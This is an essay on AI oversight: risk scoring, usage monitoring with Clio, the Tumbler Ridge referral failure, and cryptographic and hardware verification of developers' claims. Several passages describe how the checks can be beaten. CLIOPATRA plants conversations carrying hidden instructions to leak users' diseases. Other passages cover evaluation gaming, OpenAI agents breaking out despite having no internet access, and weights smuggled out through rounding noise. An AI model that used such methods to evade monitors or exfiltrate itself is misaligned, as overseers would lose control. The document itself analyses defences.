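C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system yet seen in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1. It compares the users and systems the model can affect with those the most widely deployed model can affect.

Take a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute, an autonomy of 0.6 and a reach of 0.1, perhaps because only a few hundred researchers use it:

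ECAR = 5 × 10²⁶ × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3 × 10²⁵

If the company then lets the model change software that many of its products depend on, reach might rise to 0.5:

ECAR = 5 × 10²⁶ × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 × 10²⁶

The model is the same, but its score is five times as high. In Mehta's illustration, the strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the higher score would move this model into it. The company might then have to cut the model's access to that software, stop adding users and wait for an independent evaluation.

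Two other measures can raise the requirements further. One counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and those with deeper access. The other tracks how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities rise unusually fast, and relax when progress slows.

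The numbers are the weakest part of the proposal, because nobody has calibrated autonomy or reach against real accidents. Mehta presents the thresholds only as illustrations for a pilot to test. In the paper's example, a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP has an autonomy between 0.55 and 0.85 and a reach between 0.10 and 0.25, so its score could be anywhere from about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The proposal uses the top of the range, which puts the model in the strictest tier and rewards companies for disclosing enough to narrow the range. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but it doesn't make the scale more accurate.

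Training compute can also understate the capability of an efficiently trained model. A frontier model trained on 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an autonomy of 0.7 and a reach of 0.5, would score 2.8 × 10²⁵ and miss the strictest tier. Using "effective" compute could correct this by counting better algorithms as extra compute, but someone would have to estimate how much better they are, and the developer has most of the evidence.

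The relative scales could also hide the kind of build-up that the system is supposed to detect. The industry's most autonomous model always scores 1. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous next year, their scores would not change, and an older model that stayed the same would appear to have become safer. The proposal is to judge whether the whole industry is speeding up from the combined scores of leading developers, benchmark trends and dangerous-capability tests. The benchmarks and tests would have to provide most of the evidence, because growing autonomy would barely show in the scores.

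Companies could game the measures too. Banks have lowered their official risk by choosing favourable assumptions, and regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least a set share of a standard calculation, currently 72.5 percent. If a developer claimed a reach of 0.1 for the model above and a standard table gave 0.5, the same floor would raise the model's score from 3 × 10²⁵ to about 1.1 × 10²⁶.

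The testing hours need similar protection. In the paper's example, a model needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing. It has had 1,680 hours, but these count as only 588 because most came from the company's own testers, whose time counts at 30 percent. The same team could meet the requirement with another 1,373 hours, about a month's work for eight people, without involving any outsider. Mehta suggests discounting repeated work, but a separate minimum for independent hours would be simpler to enforce.

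Another problem with multiplying the factors is that a model with no reach scores zero, however capable it is. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access, so a coordinator might have given them a reach close to zero shortly before they broke out. The proposal therefore sets a small minimum reach for very capable models and recalculates the score whenever reach changes. But for a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and an autonomy of 0.6, a minimum reach of 0.05 gives a score of only 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is too low for the strictest tier. To reach that tier, the model would need a minimum of about 0.17, which is higher than the reach of the first example.

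The proposal also has a better safeguard, which lets a dangerous result on a capability test tighten the controls immediately, whatever the model's score. Evaluators could then use the score to decide which models to examine first, while specific test results and incidents would trigger urgent responses.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

For now, a frontier developer largely decides for itself how to respond to an alarm. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Twenty days earlier, the company had said it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

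Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of the six-week training delay. Its forecasters' median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. A long delay to one training run can have a small effect on the frontier because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime and competitors keep training.

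The estimate comes from a model and covers only the effect of postponement. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a security gap that could have let someone steal its weights, the delay may be worth far more than three days. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide when the work is good enough to resume. The arrangement would be stronger if Anthropic named the security and safety tests in advance and let an outside evaluator confirm that it had passed them.

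A company that delays alone also gives its competitors time to catch up, which makes a longer delay harder to justify to investors. The rule that tightens requirements during a surge would reduce this disadvantage because it would apply to all the leading developers at once. But the two US agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinators, the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI, currently have no power to demand even the incident reports.

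## Learning how AI is used without reading everyone's conversations

Some problems never reach a reporting system because they show up only across many conversations that each look harmless. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe a group of accounts that all asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together the accounts were running a spam operation, and the company removed them.

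Monitoring real-world use can also reveal misuse that no tester would think to try. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how OpenAI learned of covert influence campaigns when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on them. Models can also show unexpected skills when customers connect them to tools their developers never tried. Other harms build up slowly. If most employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems, a flaw in one could shut the same people out of job after job, and no single employer would notice.

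The evidence of how people use AI is in their conversations, including what they type about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so this kind of monitoring comes closest to a panopticon. Software can read every conversation, which is more than Bentham's inspector could do, since he could not watch every cell at once. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that summarising and sorting 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a billion would cost about half a million dollars, so expense no longer protects people's privacy.

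### A million false alarms

Suppose a service has a billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A filter flags 99 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. A second check of the flagged users confirms 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the others.

| Stage | Dangerous users flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
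|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Both checks | 891 | About 10,000 | 8% |

The first filter is very accurate, yet only about one flag in 1,000 is correct, because dangerous users are rare. The second check improves this to about one in 12. In theory, a third check as good as the second would leave 802 dangerous users and only 100 others flagged.

However, this arithmetic holds only if the checks are independent, so that an innocent person flagged by the first is no more likely than other innocent people to be flagged by the second. Two programs that read the same text will often make the same mistakes. Anthropic's safety filters used to flag the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, and a second program might well do the same. If the second check also flagged half of the people wrongly flagged by the first, 500,000 innocent users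 would remain, and only about one flag in 560 would be correct.

A second check is more independent if it uses different evidence, such as payment records or the person's other accounts. But collecting that evidence intrudes further on the million people flagged by mistake. Having a trained person read the surrounding conversation is less intrusive, but at ten minutes a case, a million cases would take 83 people a year.

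False alarms also add up if the filter judges each conversation separately. With 100 conversations a year and a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake in each, a harmless user has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one false flag. Among a billion such users, 95 million would be falsely flagged each year.

At a minimum, a false flag means a stranger may read someone's private conversation. Some people who are wrongly flagged will lose their accounts and the work stored in them. In the worst case, police arrive at the home of someone who was writing a crime novel. People who fear this may stop asking sensitive questions, even if no filter ever flags them.

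The most effective remedy is to search a smaller group where dangerous users are more common. Suppose 200,000 people ask for a model with fewer restrictions on hacking, and 200 of them are dangerous. The same first filter would flag 198 of the dangerous users and about 200 others, so nearly half of its flags would be correct.

### Clio: summaries instead of transcripts

Many questions about how people use AI can be answered without identifying anyone. Anthropic built a system called Clio to answer them. Clio has a model read the conversations so that analysts see only descriptions of large groups of conversations.

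First, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. If a father describes his son's seizures and names their village, the summary might be "asks about side effects of epilepsy medicine". Clio then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. It discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A second model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

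Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, whose topics they knew. Clio put 94 percent under the right broad topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84 percent on a similar set of invented conversations about harmful subjects, the ones people monitoring AI use most want to understand.

To measure privacy, the researchers had a model score text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Of 5,000 real conversations, about 10 percent contained information that could identify a person or a specific small group. After the summary step, about 1.5 percent did, and none of the final group descriptions scored below 4.

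This is encouraging, but the sample was small. If each group held about 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, the test covered only about 50 descriptions. By the same calculation as for clean test results, if 6 percent of descriptions leaked private information, the test would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none.

Clio is useful for discovering common problems, but not for finding the 1,000 dangerous users in a billion. It discards small groups, so it cannot find a single extreme case of misuse. It also cannot determine what a user intends or detect a plan that someone has divided among several companies' chatbots.

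Anthropic also runs Clio differently for safety investigations. It turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is how the company caught the spam operation. It does not automatically ban anyone based on a Clio group. But the private and investigative versions are largely the same software, so users depend on the company's rules about who may run each one.

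### Outside researchers and an attack

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Laboratory tests could not have produced this finding, which could help a monitor look for slow harms.

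Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions tend to overstate problems. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a fault in every one, and may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because it lacked caveats. The company therefore advises researchers not to use these groups to measure how common a harm is, and instead to ask a fixed question that allows the answer "nothing notable".

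Anthropic also gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and the company plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) assumes a more active attacker, who adds conversations to the data. In the paper's test, the attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. If Clio requires 50 conversations in a group, the attacker submits 49 that mention the same details, so that they form a group with the target's. The 49 conversations contain hidden instructions telling the model that writes the group's description to include the target's disease.

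The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 real conversations and 100 invented medical ones as targets. With Claude models running the system, the attacker could name a disease for 17 percent of targets from the published descriptions, and was right every time. With a different family of models, the figure was 65 percent. These tests left out the final privacy check, but the researchers found separately that such checks miss major leaks. The attack became harder as the data grew, and with 100,000 conversations and Claude models it worked on only 2 percent of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

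Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical, because outsiders do not know when a study will run and each study uses a small random sample. If the sample were one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to submit about 49,000 conversations, and the target's conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the timing, and that some groups already submit huge numbers of conversations. The danger to an ordinary user today seems small, but it will grow if more outsiders get access. Raising the minimum group size would only require an attacker to submit more conversations.

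A rival system, Urania, offers a mathematical guarantee instead. The usual kind is called differential privacy, and in its simplest form it requires that for any possible result:

P(result with your conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

P is probability, and ε is a number the designer chooses. If ε is 0.1, including your conversation can make any published result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. The guarantee holds whatever the other conversations contain, so planting 49 false ones does not weaken it. The system adds random noise to achieve this, but the noise also hides small groups, so the system is even less suited to finding rare misuse.

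### What to keep and whom to identify

A company can search or hand over only what it has kept. Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic extended its storage of chats to five years for users who do not opt out of training on them. Someone who has ten conversations a week would have 2,600 stored after five years, compared with about 43 if the company deleted each one after 30 days.

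Storing conversations for a long time helps investigators trace a plan back to its beginning and lets a company search old conversations for a newly discovered kind of misuse. It also increases the amount of data that hackers could steal or future officials could demand. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer, with a fixed date for deleting those that turn out to be harmless. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps nothing. Clio excludes these customers, so anyone who relies on it for monitoring cannot see how they use AI.

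Requiring everyone to show a passport to use a chatbot would make it easier for a company to keep banned users out, but it would also attach a name to every question about an illness or a political party. A company can instead check identities only for people who want a risky function, such as help with hacking or with handling dangerous viruses. Most users would stay anonymous, and the smaller group would be easier to search accurately.

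A company can also estimate one relevant fact about a user. OpenAI (2025) described a system that would predict whether a user is under 18 and direct minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. This avoids collecting identity documents from everyone, but the company has to analyse each user's behaviour and will treat some adults as minors.

Identity checks also fail when a verified customer lets someone else use the account. Clio found several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude.

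None of this works for a model that someone runs on their own hardware. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, though, that an open-weight model often has a host, such as a cloud company, that could supply usage data.

Stricter monitoring of chatbots may drive some dangerous users to private models, but using a private model is not a sign of guilt. Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in to its own systems. To detect misuse of private models, a monitor has to rely on signs outside the conversation, such as an attack on a computer or a suspicious order for genetic material.

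### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI's software had flagged conversations describing gun violence scenarios. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) says about a dozen employees reviewed them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI's rule was to tell the police if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company decided the conversations did not meet this standard and contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

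The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, disclosed in a 26 February letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had found a second account after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had missed it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

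The province may be right, but only if the police could have found grounds to act on violent scenarios eight months before the attack, and if acting would have worked. The privacy of people who write about violence and never harm anyone also matters. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* noted that the case had raised difficult questions about balancing users' privacy and public safety, and O'Leary's letter also described referrals as a difficult choice between the two.

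OpenAI has since loosened its rule so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a threat imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

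It is unclear when the looser criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote that work on them had begun "several months ago", and Global News asked for a date but did not get one. If the criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, and might have found this one in time. A company that changes its referral rule should review its recent bans under the new rule.

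A looser rule will also report more innocent people to the police. After two checks, 891 dangerous users and 10,000 others remained. If a strict rule refers 40 percent of the dangerous users and 1 percent of the others, it reports 356 dangerous users and 100 others. If a looser rule refers 80 percent and 10 percent, it reports 713 dangerous users and 1,000 others. The looser rule finds 357 more dangerous people but also reports 900 more innocent people.

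Many people would accept that exchange to prevent shootings. To judge the actual exchange, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI refers to the police and how many of those the police consider a genuine threat. OpenAI has promised to be transparent about its referrals, and these would be the most useful figures to publish.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Software flags an account, trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, and serious cases get a deeper investigation before any referral. Users can appeal a ban, but the document mentions no way to appeal a referral, and users who don't know they were referred couldn't appeal anyway. An outside reviewer could check a sample of referrals on users' behalf.

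Until a law sets a standard for reporting serious online threats, each company chooses its own. Van Dort's article is about building a legal framework for this reporting. Such a law could define what companies must report and forbid them to report anything less serious, which would protect users from companies that report too many people to avoid blame.

The case is weak evidence for reading more conversations, since OpenAI's software had already flagged the right person and its employees had read the person's messages. OpenAI failed afterwards, when it decided not to refer the person and missed the second account. But a November media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If that happened on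 the second account, OpenAI's filters also missed a later and more specific warning.

### What governments could ask for

The lawsuit has also raised questions about when a government may see a person's conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Under a policy in force since January, OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). This rule is sensible for individual conversations because it makes officials justify each request.

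Governments can learn about broader patterns without such requests. In 2024, Stein and colleagues proposed that governments ask AI companies for several kinds of usage data, including those below.

| Data | Possible use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of requests | Measure how fast AI is spreading | Coarse, and a survey may do as well |
| Use by industry or region | Find sectors that rely heavily on AI | Shows competitors where demand is |
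| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening job applicants | Decide which uses need regulation first | Shows competitors where demand is |
| Use of tools, such as web browsers | Judge how far AI can act on its own | May reveal trade secrets |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and how well safeguards work | Rewards companies for detecting less, and may inform attackers |
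| Anonymised conversations, with users' consent | Study over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and people who consent may not be typical |

Governments could start with voluntary requests and make the important ones compulsory. Britain has precedents for both. Payment companies voluntarily give the Office for National Statistics aggregated data, and a 2017 law lets that office require businesses to answer its surveys.

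Most items on the list are totals that contain no personal information. For conversations, Stein and colleagues want either consent or technical methods that protect privacy. They also want agreements that users can understand and as few employees as possible to be able to see personal data. Data protection law would be the minimum standard.

A user's consent doesn't protect the other people mentioned in a conversation. A nurse may agree to share a conversation, but the patient described in it has not agreed. Removing names may not be enough either, since 1.5 percent of Clio's summaries still contained private information. At that rate, a million donated conversations would include 15,000 that could identify someone. It would be safer to leave the conversations with the company and give the government only totals and descriptions of large groups.

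Anthropic's pilot shows that outsiders can work this way, but the partnerships began in February 2026 and the company didn't publish the first results until August. Six months is soon enough for a study of whether people rely too much on AI for legal advice, but a new kind of cyberattack could spread in far less time. For urgent misuse, the company's own safety staff therefore have to run the search and send their findings to the government, without the names of users who have done nothing wrong.

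## Checking a developer's claims without seeing its secrets

A government that receives only a company's summary of its own records has to trust the company. If it demands the records instead, it holds the trade secrets and private conversations that the arrangement was supposed to protect. Techniques from cryptography and chip design let the government check some claims without receiving the data behind them.

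The evaluator has secrets too. Suppose AISI wants to know how well a new model answers 500 questions about dangerous viruses. The developer won't hand over the weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model. AISI won't hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model on them, and a leak could help someone make a weapon. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets:

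P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

P_D and P_E are what the developer and the evaluator want to hide, and R_D and R_E are what each needs from the other. The problem arises when each side needs something the other wants to hide. AISI may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer keeps to itself. The developer needs to know that AISI isn't misusing its access, and the obvious way to check is to read AISI's questions, which AISI wants to hide.

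Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can read them. Some developers promise certain customers not to store anything, but an evaluator can't check that. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back its fully private set.

Bucknall and his co-authors compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software might not have detected the test if the company hadn't known the procedure in such detail. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the machine.

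Keeping the test method secret from the developer can also make the test worse. After METR (then called ARC) audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide most of that help by giving evaluators more access and information. Evaluators would waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay independent.

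### Five parts of a trustworthy exchange

Structured transparency is a framework for deciding who may learn what from shared data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses the framework's five parts to organise the technical safeguards for remote testing. The table applies them to the virus test.

| Part | Meaning | In the virus test |
|---|---|---|
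| Input privacy | Neither side sees the other's data | AISI never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions |
| Output privacy | The result does not give away the data behind it | AISI receives a score, not thousands of answers that could help it copy the model |
| Input verification | Both sides can check that the data are genuine | The tested model is the one the developer will sell |
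| Output verification | Both sides can check that the agreed computation produced the result | The score comes from all 500 questions |
| Flow governance | Agreed rules control who may run what, and how anyone may use the results later | Neither side can secretly run another test or keep the other's data |

A method can be excellent at one part of this task and useless at another, so a claim that a system "preserves privacy" is little evidence that its results are true.

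### Hashed answer keys

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, a one-letter change produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords themselves.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed using hashes for exam questions whose answers would be dangerous to publish. Experts write questions and hash the answers. Each expert then tries the other experts' questions and hashes those answers too. An auditor, who never learns the answers, keeps only the questions on which enough of the hashes match, and publishes them in plain text with the hashed answers. A developer can put the questions to its model, hash the replies and count how many match the published hashes.

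An attacker can still find a hashed answer by guessing. If the answer is yes or no, this takes at most two tries. Bricman suggests slowing attackers down with a hash that takes about a minute to compute on one processor core. But if the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, one core could try them all in a week, and 1,000 rented cores could do it in ten minutes. At 5 cents per core-hour, that would cost about $8. Mixing the question into each hash forces the attacker to start again for every question, so all 500 would cost about $4,000. The attacker could reduce that cost by using a language model to choose the most likely chemicals to try first.

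Bricman replies that a hashmark only has to make guessing less attractive than other ways of finding the information, and that a model that guesses well already has some of the knowledge. The cost of guessing may deter a hobbyist, but a terrorist group could afford $4,000. Hashmarks are therefore safest when the number of possible answers is enormous, as with the full structure of an obscure molecule. The answer must also have only one correct spelling, because a nearly correct answer scores nothing.

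The published questions can draw attention to a dangerous idea. Bricman considers hiding dangerous questions among harmless ones, but if only 10 percent of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90 percent and still fail every dangerous one. A developer can also lie about its score. Bricman acknowledges that hashmarks help only developers who want to know what their models can do.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

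Secret sharing lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own data hidden. Say three developers have had 12, 7 and 30 incidents, and a monitor needs only the total. Each developer splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random between 0 and 99, then chooses a third so that the last two digits of their sum equal its count.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum of shares | Secret count |
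|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 45 | 81 | 86 | 212 | 12 |
| Developer B | 33 | 60 | 14 | 107 | 7 |
| Developer C | 72 | 18 | 40 | 130 | 30 |
| Column total | 150 | 159 | 140 | 449 | 49 |

Each developer keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the others. Developer A now holds 45, 33 and 72, which add up to 150, and publishes the last two digits, 50. Developer B publishes 59 and Developer C publishes 40. These add up to 149, and the last two digits are the true total, 49. Developer B has seen only the number 81 from Developer A, which A could have sent whatever its count was. (Two digits are enough here because the total is below 100. A real system would use much larger numbers.)

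The monitor never holds the separate counts, so it can't leak them. But if A and B tell each other their counts, they can subtract 12 and 7 from 49 and learn that C had 30 incidents. No method that publishes an exact total can prevent this. Secret sharing also doesn't verify the inputs. If C enters 3 instead of 30, the calculation still runs and gives 22.

### Enclaves and OpenMined's two trials

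A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and it issues a signed certificate identifying the code that is running. The signature depends on a secret key built into the chip. In the virus test, the developer would load the weights into the enclave, AISI would load the questions, and only the score would come out.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the trial. Anthropic supplied the model, and AISI supplied biology questions and the code to run them. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. The enclave certified that it had run only code both sides had approved. Once everything was loaded, the evaluation took less than two hours.

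The trial showed that a computation could produce a result even when a government and a company each had the power to veto it. However, it used GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, and both the model and the biology questions were already public. A leak would have harmed nobody, so the trial couldn't show how well the enclave would withstand a serious attack. Bucknall and colleagues add that this version revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator and could only run benchmarks.

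OpenMined's other trial used a simpler arrangement. After the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, more than 120 governments, companies and civil society groups formed the Christchurch Call to tackle extremist content online. In 2023, its project on algorithms let outside researchers study the French video site Dailymotion. The company put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers invented data to use while writing their code. The researchers proposed a question, Dailymotion approved it, and the code ran on the real data. The researchers found that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the real data, they and the companies avoided a long legal review.

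Dailymotion supplied the data and could refuse any question, so the reliability of the result depends on its cooperation. Beers and Toner acknowledge that future systems would need to stop a company from deleting records or substituting a different model. They still conclude that privacy and security are no longer decisive excuses for refusing access, and that scaling up is now a matter of engineering. Their conclusion is convincing for questions about usage data, where a simple server may be enough, but the GPT-2 trial is weak evidence for extending it to the weights of a frontier model.

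### Proofs and spot checks

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend puts the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If you couldn't see a difference, you would guess correctly half the time, so your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. The friend learns that the balls have different colours, but not which colour each one is.

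A developer can publish a hash of its model's weights, then prove that the model with that hash gives a particular answer to a particular question, while keeping the weights secret. This needs no trusted chip, but it takes a lot of computing. Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Most such systems also reveal the model's architecture. The proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so the proved calculation may differ slightly from the one that ran.

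The draft's main plan is to recompute samples of the developer's work. Devices that the verifier relies on tap the data centre's network cables, hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The developer keeps the original traffic as a log, which it can't alter without breaking the match with the hashes. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The developer must produce the matching originals inside a sealed room, where computers repeat the work and check that the output is the same.

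By the same arithmetic as for rare failures, if 0.1 percent of a log's entries break the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, whether the log has a million entries or a trillion. A very large operation can therefore run spot checks with a small share of its computing power. Cankaya estimates that a company with 200,000 GPUs and 17 billion requests a day could set aside 100 GPUs to prove about 11,000 requests daily. If no proof failed in a day, there would be 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules.

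But 0.028 percent of 17 billion is almost 5 million requests. If someone used 1,000 forbidden requests a day to plan a cyberattack, spot checks would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance each day of sampling any of them. Over a year, the attacker would have about a 79 percent chance of escaping detection. Spot checks are much better at detecting a large hidden training run than a small dangerous task.

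The table compares the five methods.

| Method | Who learns what | What the two sides must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed answers | The public sees the questions, and the developer learns its score | The developer's report of the score | Low | A proposal that needs only ordinary software |
| Secret sharing | Everyone learns the total | Honest inputs, and no collusion | Very low for sums, very high for large models | Usable now for simple statistics |
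| Secure enclave | Both sides learn the result | The chipmaker, and whoever guards the machine | Little extra computing, but a lot of engineering for large models | Available on leading AI chips, and tried on a small model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The verifier learns that a claim is true | The mathematics | Very high per answer | Research prototypes |
| Recomputed samples | The verifier learns whether the samples pass | The completeness of the log, and the sealed room | Little computing, but heavy physical security | A design whose parts mostly exist |

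### Designs for whole data centres

Several groups have combined these methods to check everything an AI data centre does. They have mostly planned for verifying treaties between rival governments, which is harder than enforcing domestic regulation because each side may have expert hackers and a motive to cheat.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a second data centre on neutral ground, which the developer and the verifier build, inspect and guard together. Equipment in the developer's own data centre hashes its code, data and results as the work happens. The developer later sends the encrypted originals to the neutral site, and the verifier sends its secret tests. Machines there confirm that the originals match the hashes, run the tests, release the test results and delete the data.

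The hashes could come from enclaves in the AI chips or from separate equipment on the network. Enclaves are already on sale, but the version in Nvidia's Hopper chips is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which the developer could attempt because it owns the building. Network equipment could be simpler and easier to inspect. Using both would help if their weaknesses were unrelated. For example, if a cheating developer had a 20 percent chance of beating one and a 5 percent chance of beating the other, it would have a 1 percent chance of beating both. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that does all this, but they think one could be built with a few years of serious effort.

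Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, worked out the network option in more detail. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world would pass through a gateway that hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter on the line to the verifier would give the developer an identical copy of the light signal, which the developer could use to check that only hashes are sent. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because each can compare what goes in with what comes out.

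The developer might still send out the results of forbidden work hidden in legitimate traffic. The gateway therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries almost no information, and overwrites their spare fields with random numbers. To keep either side from choosing those numbers, each side commits to its own secret value in advance, then both reveal their values and combine them.

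The largest remaining gap is that a cheat could hide data in the model's own answers. A verifier who repeats a calculation has to tolerate small deviations caused by rounding, and a cheat could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues say this is a worst case, and that developers can close the gap by making their calculations exactly repeatable. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has tested the whole design.

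MIRI's draft adds a sealed room for checking samples. It would hold at least three independently built computers: one that the developer trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Nothing leaves the room unless all the computers agree, and even then the message may be only a list of the hashes that passed. Cankaya wants the entire system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

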